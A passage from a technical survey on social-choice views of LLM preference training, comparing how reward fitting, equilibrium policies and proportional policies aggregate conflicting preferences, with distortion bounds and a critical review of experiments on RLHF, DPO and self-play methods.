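People's preferences can conflict without forming a cycle. Some users want a blunt answer and others a gentle one, and a developer who trains a single model for all of them chooses, knowingly or not, whose preferences the model will follow. Voting theorists have compared rules for such choices since the eighteenth century, and fitted rewards and equilibrium policies both follow rules those theorists already knew.

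### Training as an election

As Munos and colleagues' result implies, Bradley–Terry scores fitted to pooled comparisons rank responses by their average win rate, or *Borda score*. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. At the best-fitting scores, no small change to r(y) improves the fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

average of P(y beats z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

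where z comes from the distribution that supplied the comparison data. The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo found this identity in 1929 while rating tournament players, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell pointed out in 2023 that it applies to RLHF. With a KL penalty, training still raises the probability of the response with the highest Borda score by the largest factor.

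The equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery and can make a different choice, as it did in Liu and colleagues' example of five labellers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rankings for five people choosing a colour. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. The table shows the votes for each pair of colours.

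| | Against red | Against green | Against blue | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Borda picks red by seven wins to six, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. If every pair is equally common in the data, the fitted scores predict that red beats blue 58 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 40 per cent. The maximal lottery always picks blue.

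Green affects this result even though nobody ranks it first. Without green, Borda would pick blue by three votes to two. A language model's developer strongly influences which alternatives appear, often without meaning to, because models write many near-copies of the same answer. If the data include three shades of blue that people can't tell apart, red and blue have equal Borda scores. With four shades, blue wins, although nobody's tastes have changed. Exact copies don't affect the total probability that a maximal lottery gives to an answer, but near-copies can, however close they are. For rewards, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang suggest giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours. They prove that this makes the fitted scores stable, but the developer has to decide how to measure closeness.

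Swamy and colleagues liken reward fitting to a third rule, Copeland's, which counts how many majority contests each response wins. Blue wins here under Copeland's rule, with two contests to red's one, which seems to contradict the Borda result. But their formula adds up each response's margins over its rivals. This gives the Borda ranking for percentages such as 60 to 40 when all rivals count equally, and it amounts to counting contests only when every preference is unanimous or tied, as in their example. Their comparison does hold when developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, a common practice according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Fitting scores to those labels gives Copeland's ranking, and developers who take this step to reduce noise may not realise they have changed the voting rule.

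A reward model with too few features may not follow either rule. Suppose the reward depends only on length, and everyone prefers a 101-word answer to a 100-word one, and both to a 500-word one. The comparisons with the 500-word answer lead the model to favour shorter answers, so it scores the 100-word answer above the 101-word one. Ge and colleagues prove that rewards that are linear in fixed features can contradict a unanimous preference under many loss functions, including Bradley–Terry's. Large reward models have far richer features, so failures this blatant should be rarer.

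### How much utility a method can lose

We can't tell from the rankings alone whether red or blue is better for the five people. Suppose each colour gives each person a utility between 0 and 1. Both populations in the table have the rankings from the example.

| | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1, three people | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Population 1, two people | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Population 1, average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
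| Population 2, three people | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Population 2, two people | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Population 2, average | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Red is a good compromise in population 1, and choosing blue would reduce average utility by a factor of 1.6. In population 2, choosing red would reduce it by a factor of 4.3.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study the worst case of this ratio, which voting theorists call *distortion*. If people always chose the response with the higher utility, comparisons would contain no information about how much they cared, and Borda's distortion would be infinite. Gölz and colleagues instead assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with her own utilities:

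P(she prefers y to y') = σ(β · (u(y) − u(y'))).

The sharpness β is the same for everyone. Someone who barely cares chooses almost at random, so the pooled percentages contain some information about how strongly people feel.

The information is incomplete because σ is curved. Gölz and colleagues deal with this by bounding the curve with straight lines. Let U(y) be the average utility of y, L = 1/4 the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β its average slope between 0 and β. Then

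P(y beats y') − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · U(y) − ℓ · U(y')).

We only need to check this inequality for one person, because the right side is linear and the inequality therefore still holds after averaging over people. If she likes y at least as much as y', the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the left side is at most βL(u(y) − u(y')). If she likes y less, the curve lies below the straight line from −β to 0, so the left side is at most βℓ(u(y) − u(y')). Since ℓ is no larger than L, both expressions are at most β(L · u(y) − ℓ · u(y')).

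The bound for the equilibrium policy π now takes two lines. Let π_best be the policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival, including π_best, so

0 ≤ P(π beats π_best) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · U(π) − ℓ · U(π_best)).

Rearranging gives U(π_best)/U(π) ≤ L/ℓ, which equals (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The proof for Borda must apply the inequality twice, because the Borda winner may lose to the best response. The first application compares the Borda winner with the average response in the data, and the second compares the best response with that average, which gives a bound of (L/ℓ)².

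| β | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | Bound for the equilibrium policy | Bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 per cent | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88 per cent | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3 per cent | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995 per cent | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Borda's true worst case may be lower than its bound. Gölz and colleagues prove only that this worst case is higher than the equilibrium policy's at every β, and at least about β when β is large.

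No method can improve on the equilibrium policy's bound if each person supplies only one comparison. Suppose β = 5 and a fifth of people get utility 1 from response A and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.1 from every other response. People then split almost exactly evenly on every pair, and a slight adjustment to the minority's size makes the split exact. A's average utility is 0.20 and every other response's is 0.08, a ratio of 2.5. But the comparisons don't reveal which response is A, so a developer choosing among many responses can only guess.

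### What a KL limit changes

These bounds assume no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy. If a developer limits the KL divergence from the reference, the argument for the equilibrium policy still holds, provided that the policies it is compared with meet the same limit. These include the best policy within that limit. The bound also covers training with a KL penalty, where the comparison is with the best policy whose KL divergence from the reference is no greater than the trained policy's.

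RLHF has no such protection, and its worst case grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example that has three responses. The version below uses β = 5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97 per cent of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3 per cent of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |
| Rate of beating C | 3.2 per cent | 3.6 per cent | – |

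People prefer A to B 71 per cent of the time. But B does slightly better than A against C, because B's few supporters nearly always choose it over C. If C is 150 times as common in the data as A or B, the comparisons with C mostly determine the fitted scores, so B scores higher than A.

This mistake does no harm if the policy can write C, which has the highest score and the highest utility. Suppose instead that the reference policy writes A and B equally often and C almost never. A KL limit of log 2 lets the policy always write A or always write B, but not write C often enough to matter. RLHF makes the policy write B almost always, though B has less than a sixth of A's average utility. The equilibrium policy writes A, because A beats B. At β = 10, a similar example makes RLHF's choice 500 times worse than the best permitted one.

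The example depends on the data nearly always including a response that the reference policy almost never writes. A developer who compares the reference policy's own responses avoids this mismatch. In 2025, Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do in that case. A developer who trains a small model on a published dataset of other models' responses could have such a mismatch, though 150 to 1 would be extreme.

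The example also works only if the penalty is very weak. The fitted scores of A and B differ by about 0.03, so at τ = 0.1 RLHF would choose B over A just 57 per cent of the time. The exponential bound is therefore a better reason to collect comparisons from the model being trained than to give up on rewards.

If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited at any β. Gölz and colleagues see the same risk in public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks models by Bradley–Terry scores and shows visitors new and highly ranked models more often than others.

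### Guarantees for each group

A policy can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Suppose half of users get utility 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Any policy that chooses between the two responses without information about the user's group gives an average utility of 0.5. A policy with that information can give everyone 1.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the equilibrium approach to models that have information about their users. The developer defines groups of users in advance, and a user may belong to several. The algorithm keeps a separate distribution over responses for each group. When a user arrives, the algorithm mixes the distributions of her groups. She compares a response from the mixture with another response, and the algorithm updates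 the distributions of all her groups. The final policy averages the mixtures from every round. With enough users, no fixed policy beats it by a noticeable margin within any group, so the bound L/ℓ holds for every group at once. If a group's members all share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to always produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

The experiment tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Characteristics such as age and expertise defined six overlapping groups. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, and held-out ratings measured utility. The table shows the average distortion in the worst-off group when people always choose the coffee they rated higher.

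| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 |
| Uniform random choice | 1.12 |
| Groupwise algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Equilibrium policy for the whole population | 1.28 |

Both methods that ignored groups raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups, so choosing at random was better for the worst-off group. These results are more encouraging than the theory, which gives no guarantee when choices follow ratings exactly. Even with noisier choices, it would take roughly 380,000 comparisons to keep a rival's win rate to at most 55 per cent in a group containing half the population.

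Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data. The algorithm handles a short list of fixed responses, but nobody can list every text a language model might write, so a practical version would need a network that generalises across responses.

### When the majority takes everything

Without information about groups, the equilibrium policy gives everyone the Condorcet winner when there is one, however large the minority that dislikes it. More generally, if no two responses tie, the policy produces only responses from the *Smith set*, the smallest set whose members all beat every response outside it. When there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set.

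*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* examines whether replacing the win probability P with another payoff h(P) would change this. If h is continuous at 1/2, the equilibrium stays within the Smith set exactly when

h(P) + h(1 − P) = 2h(1/2), and h(P) < h(1/2) whenever P < 1/2.

The win probability and its logit both meet the conditions. The logarithm of the win probability violates the first condition, as does a preference model whose output depends on the order of the two responses. A developer can fix the preference model by averaging its outputs over both orders.

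An even weaker condition ensures that the equilibrium policy always outputs a Condorcet winner when there is one: h(P) must be at least h(1/2) when P is above 1/2 and lower than h(1/2) when P is below it. A preference model that turns a true 51 per cent into 90 per cent would therefore lead to the same policy. This protects the developer from such errors, but it also means that a bare majority determines the output as fully as a near-unanimous one.

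Some researchers prefer a policy that matches the split in opinion. Under Bradley–Terry, this *preference-matching* policy is π ∝ exp(r), so if 51 per cent of people prefer the first of two responses, the policy writes it 51 per cent of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that no smooth h makes this policy the unique equilibrium in every case. A more general payoff can achieve this if it depends on the number of possible responses, but for text that number is enormous and usually unknown.

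The theorem covers games without a KL penalty. With a logit payoff, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the penalised equilibrium is exactly the preference-matching policy, π ∝ exp(r), when preferences follow Bradley–Terry. A uniform reference policy over all possible texts would produce gibberish, but Xiao and colleagues achieve matching with a modified form of RLHF. Matching may not be a good goal when there are many bad responses. If one response has a reward of 5 and a thousand have a reward of 0, the preference-matching policy produces the good one only 13 per cent of the time.

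### Answering in proportion

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes matching the policy's probability of giving each response to the share of people who rank that response first. Picking a person at random and giving her favourite would do this, but pairwise percentages don't determine the shares, since two populations with different favourites can produce the same percentages.

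They do limit the shares. Everyone whose favourite is y prefers it to each alternative, so y's share of first choices can't exceed

u(y) = the lowest value of P(y beats y') over all alternatives y'.

Kim and colleagues make the policy proportional to u. In the colour example, u is 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green. The policy therefore answers blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent, which matches the first choices exactly.

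The match is not always so good. Suppose half of people rank A above C above B, and the other half rank B above C above A. Then u is 0.5 for all three, so the policy writes C a third of the time although it is nobody's favourite. In general, each response's probability is at least its share of first choices divided by the sum of all the u values. The developer can calculate that sum from the percentages to find out how far from proportional the policy could be. A group with a share w of the population also can't push its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its other preferences.

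As the colour example shows, no method can always be proportional and always produce a Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a compromise by setting κ in π ∝ u · exp(κu). With κ = 0 the policy is proportional to u, and as κ grows it concentrates on the response with the highest u. Pásztor and colleagues' Leader chooses that same response when there are no penalties.

The next table shows results for film rankings from 1,297 people and for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. The win rate is measured against a uniform random choice for the films and against the original model for Qwen. Proportionality is the lowest ratio of a response's probability to its share of first choices, so 0 means that the policy essentially never picks some group's favourite.

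| Task and method | Win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Films, RLHF | 78 per cent | 0 |
| Films, equilibrium policy | 77 per cent | 0 |
| Films, proportional (κ = 0) | 60 per cent | 0.49 |
| Qwen on colour questions, DPO | 86 per cent | 0 |
| Qwen on colour questions, proportional | 62 per cent | 0.09 |
| Qwen on ordinary prompts (style), DPO | 85 per cent | 0.38 |
| Qwen on ordinary prompts (style), proportional | 84 per cent | 0.50 |

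The trade-off is steep for films and colours but slight for ordinary prompts. GPT-4.1 both supplied the comparisons for the ordinary prompts and classified the model's responses. Kim and colleagues think this blurred the differences.

Even when people care only about getting their favourite, a proportional policy satisfies fewer of them on average than always giving the most popular answer. In the colour example, always answering blue gives 60 per cent of people their favourite, while the proportional policy gives it to 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). However, the proportional policy is fairer to the two people who prefer red.

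### Strength of feeling

Supporters of a scalar reward can object that win rates do not measure how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 per cent of people get a utility of 0.1 from X and 0 from Y, while the other 40 per cent get 0 from X and 1 from Y. A majority prefers X, but Y has the higher average utility, at 0.40 compared with 0.06.

Whether this misleads the developer depends on β. At β = 5, X wins only 38 per cent of comparisons, because people with a slight preference for X often choose Y. At β = 50, they choose X almost every time, so X wins 60 per cent and the equilibrium policy always writes it. Fitting a reward doesn't help, because with only two responses, the one that wins more often also gets the higher score. The objection therefore applies to both objectives when a developer uses the same comparisons for each.

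The distortion bounds assume that consistent choices indicate strong feelings, and that this relationship is the same for every person and every pair of responses. This assumption is often doubtful. People who care a great deal may still choose inconsistently because the responses are hard to judge, as with the earlier medical questions. Nearly everyone prefers a text without a spelling mistake, though few benefit much from the correction. The assumption also gives a careful labeller more weight than a careless one who cares just as much.

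Keeping utilities between 0 and 1 is another substantive assumption, because it limits how much any one person's feelings can count. The ratios also depend on where zero is set. For example, if every response had a utility of at least 0.5, no method's distortion could exceed 2, however large β was.

Average utility may not be the right goal either. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 0.6, while another gives half of people 0.9 and the rest 0.3. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about the worst-off would choose the first. She may not be able to identify it from one comparison per person, because people who are indifferent between two responses can produce the same even split as people with strong, opposing preferences.

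A developer can learn more by asking each person several questions and keeping that person's answers together. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes models in which two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of people, given some assumptions about their tastes. Response times may also help show how strongly people feel.

In the earlier example where every comparison appeared to split evenly, three questions per person would be enough to identify A. If each person compares A with three other responses and chooses independently each time, 24 per cent of people choose A all three times, compared with 12.5 per cent if everyone were indifferent. If the minority hated A and everyone else mildly liked it, the figure would be 19 per cent.

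## What training experiments have found

Most of the arguments so far compare the policies that different objectives would produce if training worked perfectly. Real training often falls well short. In the most carefully controlled comparison of objectives, by Zhang and Ranganath, how well training succeeded mattered more than which objective was used.

### A comparison with known preferences

The experiment used Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, and two public datasets: Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses (HH) and OpenAssistant (OASST). To know the true preferences exactly, Zhang and Ranganath trained another copy of Pythia as a judge and replaced the datasets' labels with the judge's. The judge was only 69 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons, but this matters little here because the same judge also measured the final win rates. Zhang and Ranganath also multiplied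 the judge's log-odds by five, which turns a 60 per cent preference into an 88 per cent one.

They then trained the model to beat its starting version, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. They tried three choices of h, four values of τ from 0.001 to 1, and three sources of preference probabilities: a reward model, a preference model and the judge. The table shows the lowest and highest win rates over the starting model, in per cent, across the four values of τ.

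| Dataset | Source of probabilities | Logarithm | Logit | Identity (ordinary win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Reward model | 34–49 | 55–70 | 52–70 |
| HH | Preference model | 38–67 | 42–69 | 43–70 |
| HH | Judge | 35–53 | 42–55 | 45–68 |
| OASST | Reward model | 55–63 | 58–67 | 50–62 |
| OASST | Preference model | 59–62 | 49–65 | 54–65 |
| OASST | Judge | 56–60 | 44–54 | 52–67 |

RLHF, which uses the logit with a reward model, had win rates of 54.6 to 70.5 per cent on HH and 58.5 to 66.7 per cent on OASST. The most direct win-rate method, which uses the identity with a preference model, came close to RLHF's highest win rates at its best τ, with 69.9 per cent on HH and 64.9 per cent on OASST.

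No objective was consistently best. The ordinary win rate beat the logit in seven of eight pairings when the probabilities came from the judge, but the logit won six of eight when they came from a reward model. Noise may explain the reversal. The sharpened judge often gives probabilities near 0 or 1, where the logit is very large in magnitude, so a few sampled pairs can dominate an update. A reward model's scores are probably smoother.

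Knowing the true preferences didn't reliably help either. In 19 of the 72 settings, the trained model lost to the model it started from. In one of these runs, the model was trained to maximise the ordinary win rate at τ = 1 using the judge's own probabilities, and it beat the starting model only 45 per cent of the time. The exact optimum of that problem cannot lose to the starting model, because if it did, leaving the model unchanged would give a higher value of the objective.

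### The case for improving optimisation first

Zhang and Ranganath conclude that developers should worry less about which win-rate objective to use and more about optimising it well. Across all the settings, a lower training loss went with a higher win rate (p < 0.0001), while they found no significant effect of h, τ or the source of the probabilities. Some of this correlation follows from how the loss is defined, since the loss for the ordinary win-rate objective is the KL penalty minus an estimate of the win rate. It is more surprising that the pattern held across objectives whose losses have different scales.

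Another of their experiments supports the conclusion more strongly. RLHF maximises the average of r(y). The equivalent win-rate objective maximises the average of r(y) − r(y'), where y' comes from the starting model. Training cannot change y', so the two objectives have the same optimum and the same average gradient, but sampling y' adds noise. At τ = 0.001 on HH, RLHF reached 70.5 per cent and the noisier version 51.8. At τ = 0.1 on OASST, the noisier version did better, with 73.1 per cent against 66.7. Two forms of the same objective can therefore differ by 19 points, so a difference of that size between two objectives is weak evidence that one is better.

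Zhang and Ranganath also calculated the win rate each method would achieve on OASST if its objective were optimised exactly. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses came close to its calculated win rate, as did DPO with strong regularisation, but RLHF fell well short. This reverses the theoretical ranking, in which RLHF has the best objective and supervised fine-tuning the worst. Zhang and Ranganath suggest running RLHF with several random seeds and combining methods that have different strengths.

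The evidence comes from one small model and one reinforcement learning algorithm with mostly default settings. Each estimate of the objective used one response from the policy and one from its opponent, and the final test used only 100 prompts. Newer algorithms compare a group of responses to each prompt, which averages out some of the noise. The experiments therefore show that poor optimisation can hide the effect of the objective, but this problem may be smaller in larger and better-tuned runs.

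### Early tests of self-play

Munos and colleagues compared RLHF with Nash-MD on a summarisation task. The reward model and the preference model each had three billion parameters and were trained on the same set of about 93,000 comparisons. The preference model was slightly more accurate on test data, at about 78 per cent compared with 76.

The table shows how Nash-MD did against RLHF at different mixing weights, which set the opponent it trained against. The independent verdicts come from PaLM 2, a much larger model that was not used in training. The last column instead uses the preference model from training and includes each policy's KL penalty.

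| Mixing weight | Win rate over RLHF, PaLM 2 | Payoff against RLHF, training preference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9 | 74.1 |
| 0.125 | 59.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.25 | 51.9 | 75.2 |
| 0.375 | 56.1 | 74.4 |
| 0.5 | 50.1 | 66.1 |
| 0.625 | 43.6 | 45.0 |
| 0.75 | 28.4 | 34.0 |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8 | 16.7 |

The best version beat RLHF in 59.8 per cent of comparisons judged by PaLM 2. Pure self-play roughly tied with the best version, given the margin of error of 2.3 points. A weight of 0.25 scored lower than both neighbouring weights by more than sampling error would explain, so scores probably vary by several points between training runs. Some of the best version's lead may therefore be due to chance, because it was the highest-scoring of eight runs.

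The self-play policy appears to beat RLHF about three to one in the last column, but PaLM 2 rated them about equal. The KL penalty could explain part of this difference, because the RLHF policy may have moved further from the starting model. The self-play policy may also have learned to score well on the preference model in ways that did not improve its PaLM 2 ratings.

Munos and colleagues decline to say which approach is better. They point out that the two approaches depend on different learned models, whose quality also affects the results, and that they did not tune the methods thoroughly. They did try five values of τ for RLHF and four for the Nash methods.

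The simulated control tasks mentioned earlier keep more of the set-up constant. Self-play and a continually refitted reward model used the same reinforcement learning algorithms, so only the source of the reward differed. When a true reward determined the preferences, which should favour a reward model, self-play did as well or better. Self-play also did better on a task where the goal was to earn as much reward as possible while limiting the amount earned in the last quarter of an attempt. But the reward model scored each moment separately, so it could not represent that limit. A reward model for text scores the whole response, so it doesn't have this limitation.

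Freezing the reward model partway through training consistently made the results worse. The self-play runs also had fresh preference comparisons throughout, so comparing self-play with a frozen reward model would mix the effect of self-play with the effect of newer data.

### Benchmark results for newer methods

Most recent tests of self-play report a length-controlled win rate, meaning one corrected for response length, on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0.

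*S-SPPO* (2026) compares self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) with iterative DPO, which collects new responses in each round. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) compares direct Nash optimisation with DPO on a fixed dataset. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name (GPRL) and compares it with reinforcement learning from a Bradley–Terry reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

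| Source | Starting model | Labels for the new method | Judge | Opponent | Baseline | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S-SPPO* | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | PairRM | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Iterative DPO, 22.3 | SPPO, 28.5 | 6.2 |
| Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Fixed-data DPO, 37.0 | Direct Nash, 45.3 | 8.3 |
| Tsai and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Fixed-data DPO, 7.1 | Direct Nash, 18.4 | 11.4 |
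| Umer and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Preference model (8B) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Reward model (8B), 41.9 | GPRL, 56.5 | 14.6 |

The SPPO comparison is the best controlled of these, because the DPO runs used the same prompts, method of generating responses, preference model and rule for choosing a checkpoint, and differed only in the loss. *S-SPPO* also reports that an iterative version of IPO reached only 20.1 per cent under the same conditions. IPO's loss also comes from a win-rate objective, so maximising win rate cannot by itself explain SPPO's advantage over DPO. The advantage may come from giving each response its own target.

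A different iterative DPO run, by the company Snorkel, also did much better. Snorkel trained a Mistral model with three rounds of DPO and the same preference model, PairRM. That model had a length-controlled win rate of 26.4 per cent. Its ordinary win rate was 30.2 per cent, compared with 31.0 for SPPO. The two DPO models differ by 4.1 points in length-controlled win rate, about twice the gap between SPPO and the better DPO model.

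SPPO's gains on AlpacaEval did not always extend to other tests. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset and only a few benchmarks. Between the first and third rounds of training Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.7 to 38.8 per cent, but the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 31.0 to 29.8, and the MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.93. *S-SPPO* calls these declines a severe collapse, which seems too strong for such small changes. Its method treats responses with nearly the same meaning as closer to ties and keeps the model's internal representations of different responses apart. This raised the final AlpacaEval score to 41.0 per cent and the Arena-Hard score to 31.5.

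### What made direct Nash optimisation work

Tsai and colleagues re-implemented the practical version of direct Nash optimisation, with GPT-4o as the stronger model. In each of three rounds, GPT-4o rated five responses from the current model and one of its own on a scale from 0 to 6. They then trained the model on pairs of responses whose ratings were far enough apart, plus some pairs from earlier rounds.

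Comparing direct Nash optimisation with the fixed-data DPO baseline is a poor test of the equilibrium objective. The loss is the same as in ordinary DPO, and because each response gets a single rating, the preferences between responses to a prompt cannot form a cycle. The methods differ in their training data. The baseline learned from responses by language models from 2023 or earlier, while direct Nash optimisation learned from fresh responses and from GPT-4o's answers.

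Those changes seem to explain much of the gain. In separate Llama runs, removing GPT-4o's answers reduced the length-controlled win rate from 43.9 to 37.0 per cent, the same as with fixed-data DPO. In a matched comparison, removing the pairs from earlier rounds lowered the win rate by about 10 points. Tsai and colleagues cite Lanchantin and colleagues, who found that generating new responses every few updates works about as well as generating them continuously, and much better than using a fixed dataset.

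The amount of data had little effect on the win rate. Raising the minimum gap in ratings from one point to five cut the number of training pairs from about 149,000 to 1,800, but changed the win rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. Changing the implementation had a larger effect. With a minimum gap of two points, three set-ups had win rates of 45.3, 43.9 and 37.7 per cent, though the last had a lower limit on training steps as well as different code. The choice between two learning rates changed win rates by 5 to 10 percentage points.

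Tuning could also reverse the ranking of algorithms. Tsai and colleagues ran SPPO with little tuning, and the resulting model scored 31.3 per cent, slightly below the starting model's 31.7. They rightly draw no conclusion about SPPO from this, since SPPO improved the previous version of Llama by almost 16 points in the experiments described above. But researchers who tune their own method more carefully than their baselines could easily produce a gap as large as those in the table.

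Tsai and colleagues report that iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) brought a supervised Llama 3 8B model to 42.6 per cent on AlpacaEval using an open preference model. This shows that a high score does not require labels from a proprietary model, but the result alone does not show how much the Nash objective contributed.

### Reward models and preference models of equal size

If the preference model in an experiment is larger than the reward model, any difference between the resulting policies could come from size.

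Umer and colleagues avoid this problem. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models and general preference models on the same data, at two and eight billion parameters, and used each to train Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table shows the results for SPPO and for general preference optimisation (GPO), a similar algorithm that uses the preference model's log-odds.

| Algorithm and size | Length-controlled win rate, reward model | Length-controlled win rate, preference model | Ordinary win rate, reward model | Ordinary win rate, preference model |
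|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 40.0 | 36.1 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| SPPO, 8B | 42.6 | 39.5 | 40.9 | 41.6 |
| GPO, 2B | 42.2 | 37.7 | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| GPO, 8B | 40.4 | 39.0 | 38.6 | 41.5 |

In every row, the preference model gave a higher ordinary win rate but a lower length-controlled one. It also led to longer answers, with an average length of 3,249 compared with 1,969 in the last row. The preference models' apparent advantage therefore depends on whether the judge's preference for longer answers is justified.

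The same experiments come close to comparing a win-rate objective with a reward objective when both use the same reward model. SPPO converts the model's scores into win rates, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, maximises the scores directly. With the larger reward model, SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6 per cent and GRPO reached 41.9 per cent. With the smaller one, they reached 40.0 and 39.9 per cent. The algorithms also differ in how often they generate new responses, which could offset an effect of the objective. Still, these results give little sign that choosing win rate over reward makes much difference.

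Umer and colleagues got a much larger improvement from their own method, GPRL, which uses a general preference model made up of three of the circles described earlier. For each prompt, the policy generates eight responses, and GPRL calculates how well each does against the other seven on each circle. It puts the three results on a common scale before combining them, so that no circle dominates just because its numbers are larger. A controller also reduces the weight of any circle that starts to account for too much of the variation.

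GPRL reached 56.5 per cent, compared with 41.9 for GRPO with a reward model. GPRL with only one circle reached 44.2 per cent. A single circle can represent cyclic preferences, so the ability to represent cycles probably contributed little. Most of the gain came from having several dimensions and handling them separately. Normalising each circle separately to a common scale added about 4 points, and the controller added 3.7. Several ordinary reward scores for qualities such as accuracy and safety might work just as well if a developer normalised them in the same way.

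The timing of the comparison also favours GPRL, because Umer and colleagues compare the methods after the third pass through the data, when GRPO's results had already peaked and declined. On a newer version of Arena-Hard, GPRL won 1.3 per cent of comparisons and GRPO 0.8 per cent, a difference of two or three questions out of 500. The improvement on AlpacaEval is stronger evidence for GPRL, because its ordinary win rate was also almost 8 points higher even though its answers were shorter.

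### What the benchmarks can measure

AlpacaEval measures win rate against a fixed opponent, so it favours methods that maximise win rate over those that maximise reward, especially if the training judge resembles the test judge. When a model trained to maximise reward scores lower, the benchmark doesn't show whether its answers were more valuable. AlpacaEval is also an incomplete test of an equilibrium policy, because it uses only one opponent.

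The overlap between training and test judges is most obvious in the experiments of Tsai and colleagues, where GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers, rated all of them, judged the final test and served as one of the opponents. Tsai and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues showing that judges favour models trained on data from the same judge or a related model. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the trained Llama model's gain over its starting point fell from 13.6 to 8.4 points. GPT-4o may have given better ratings, or its ratings may have trained the model to write the kind of answers GPT-4o favours. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because GPT-4o was still the judge in the final test.

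Changing the test judge can alter the conclusion. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-evaluated published Llama 3 8B models that other researchers had trained with DPO and related methods. The original Arena-Hard judge was no longer available, so it used newer judges, including GPT-4.1. Every preference-trained model scored below the supervised model, although the same methods had looked better on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. If a newer judge can make preference training look harmful rather than helpful, a gap of a few points between two preference-training methods is weak evidence that one is better.

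None of the comparisons above used people to judge the final models. All of the comparisons started from models released in 2024 or earlier, which are much weaker than current ones. Stronger starting models may have less to gain from preference training, or their mistakes may be harder for a judge to notice.

### Rewards in current training

Many developers now use GRPO or one of its variants. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and each response receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then raises the probability of responses with positive results and lowers the probability of the others.

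*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists three sources of reward: a program that checks the answer, a language-model judge that scores it against written criteria, and a reward model trained on preferences. It uses the reward model for open-ended tasks. *Rufus-Air*, the open recipe described earlier, also uses a published reward model for its RLHF stage, while *Thomson* uses DPO. Scalar scores therefore remain common in published work, even though methods based on general preferences have been available since 2023.

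A developer can also use comparisons as the reward, as in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026). The self-play reward described earlier, the share of comparisons that a response wins, fits easily into this kind of training because the other responses in the group can serve as opponents. A developer who uses this reward is training by self-play, even if she isn't trying to reach an equilibrium.

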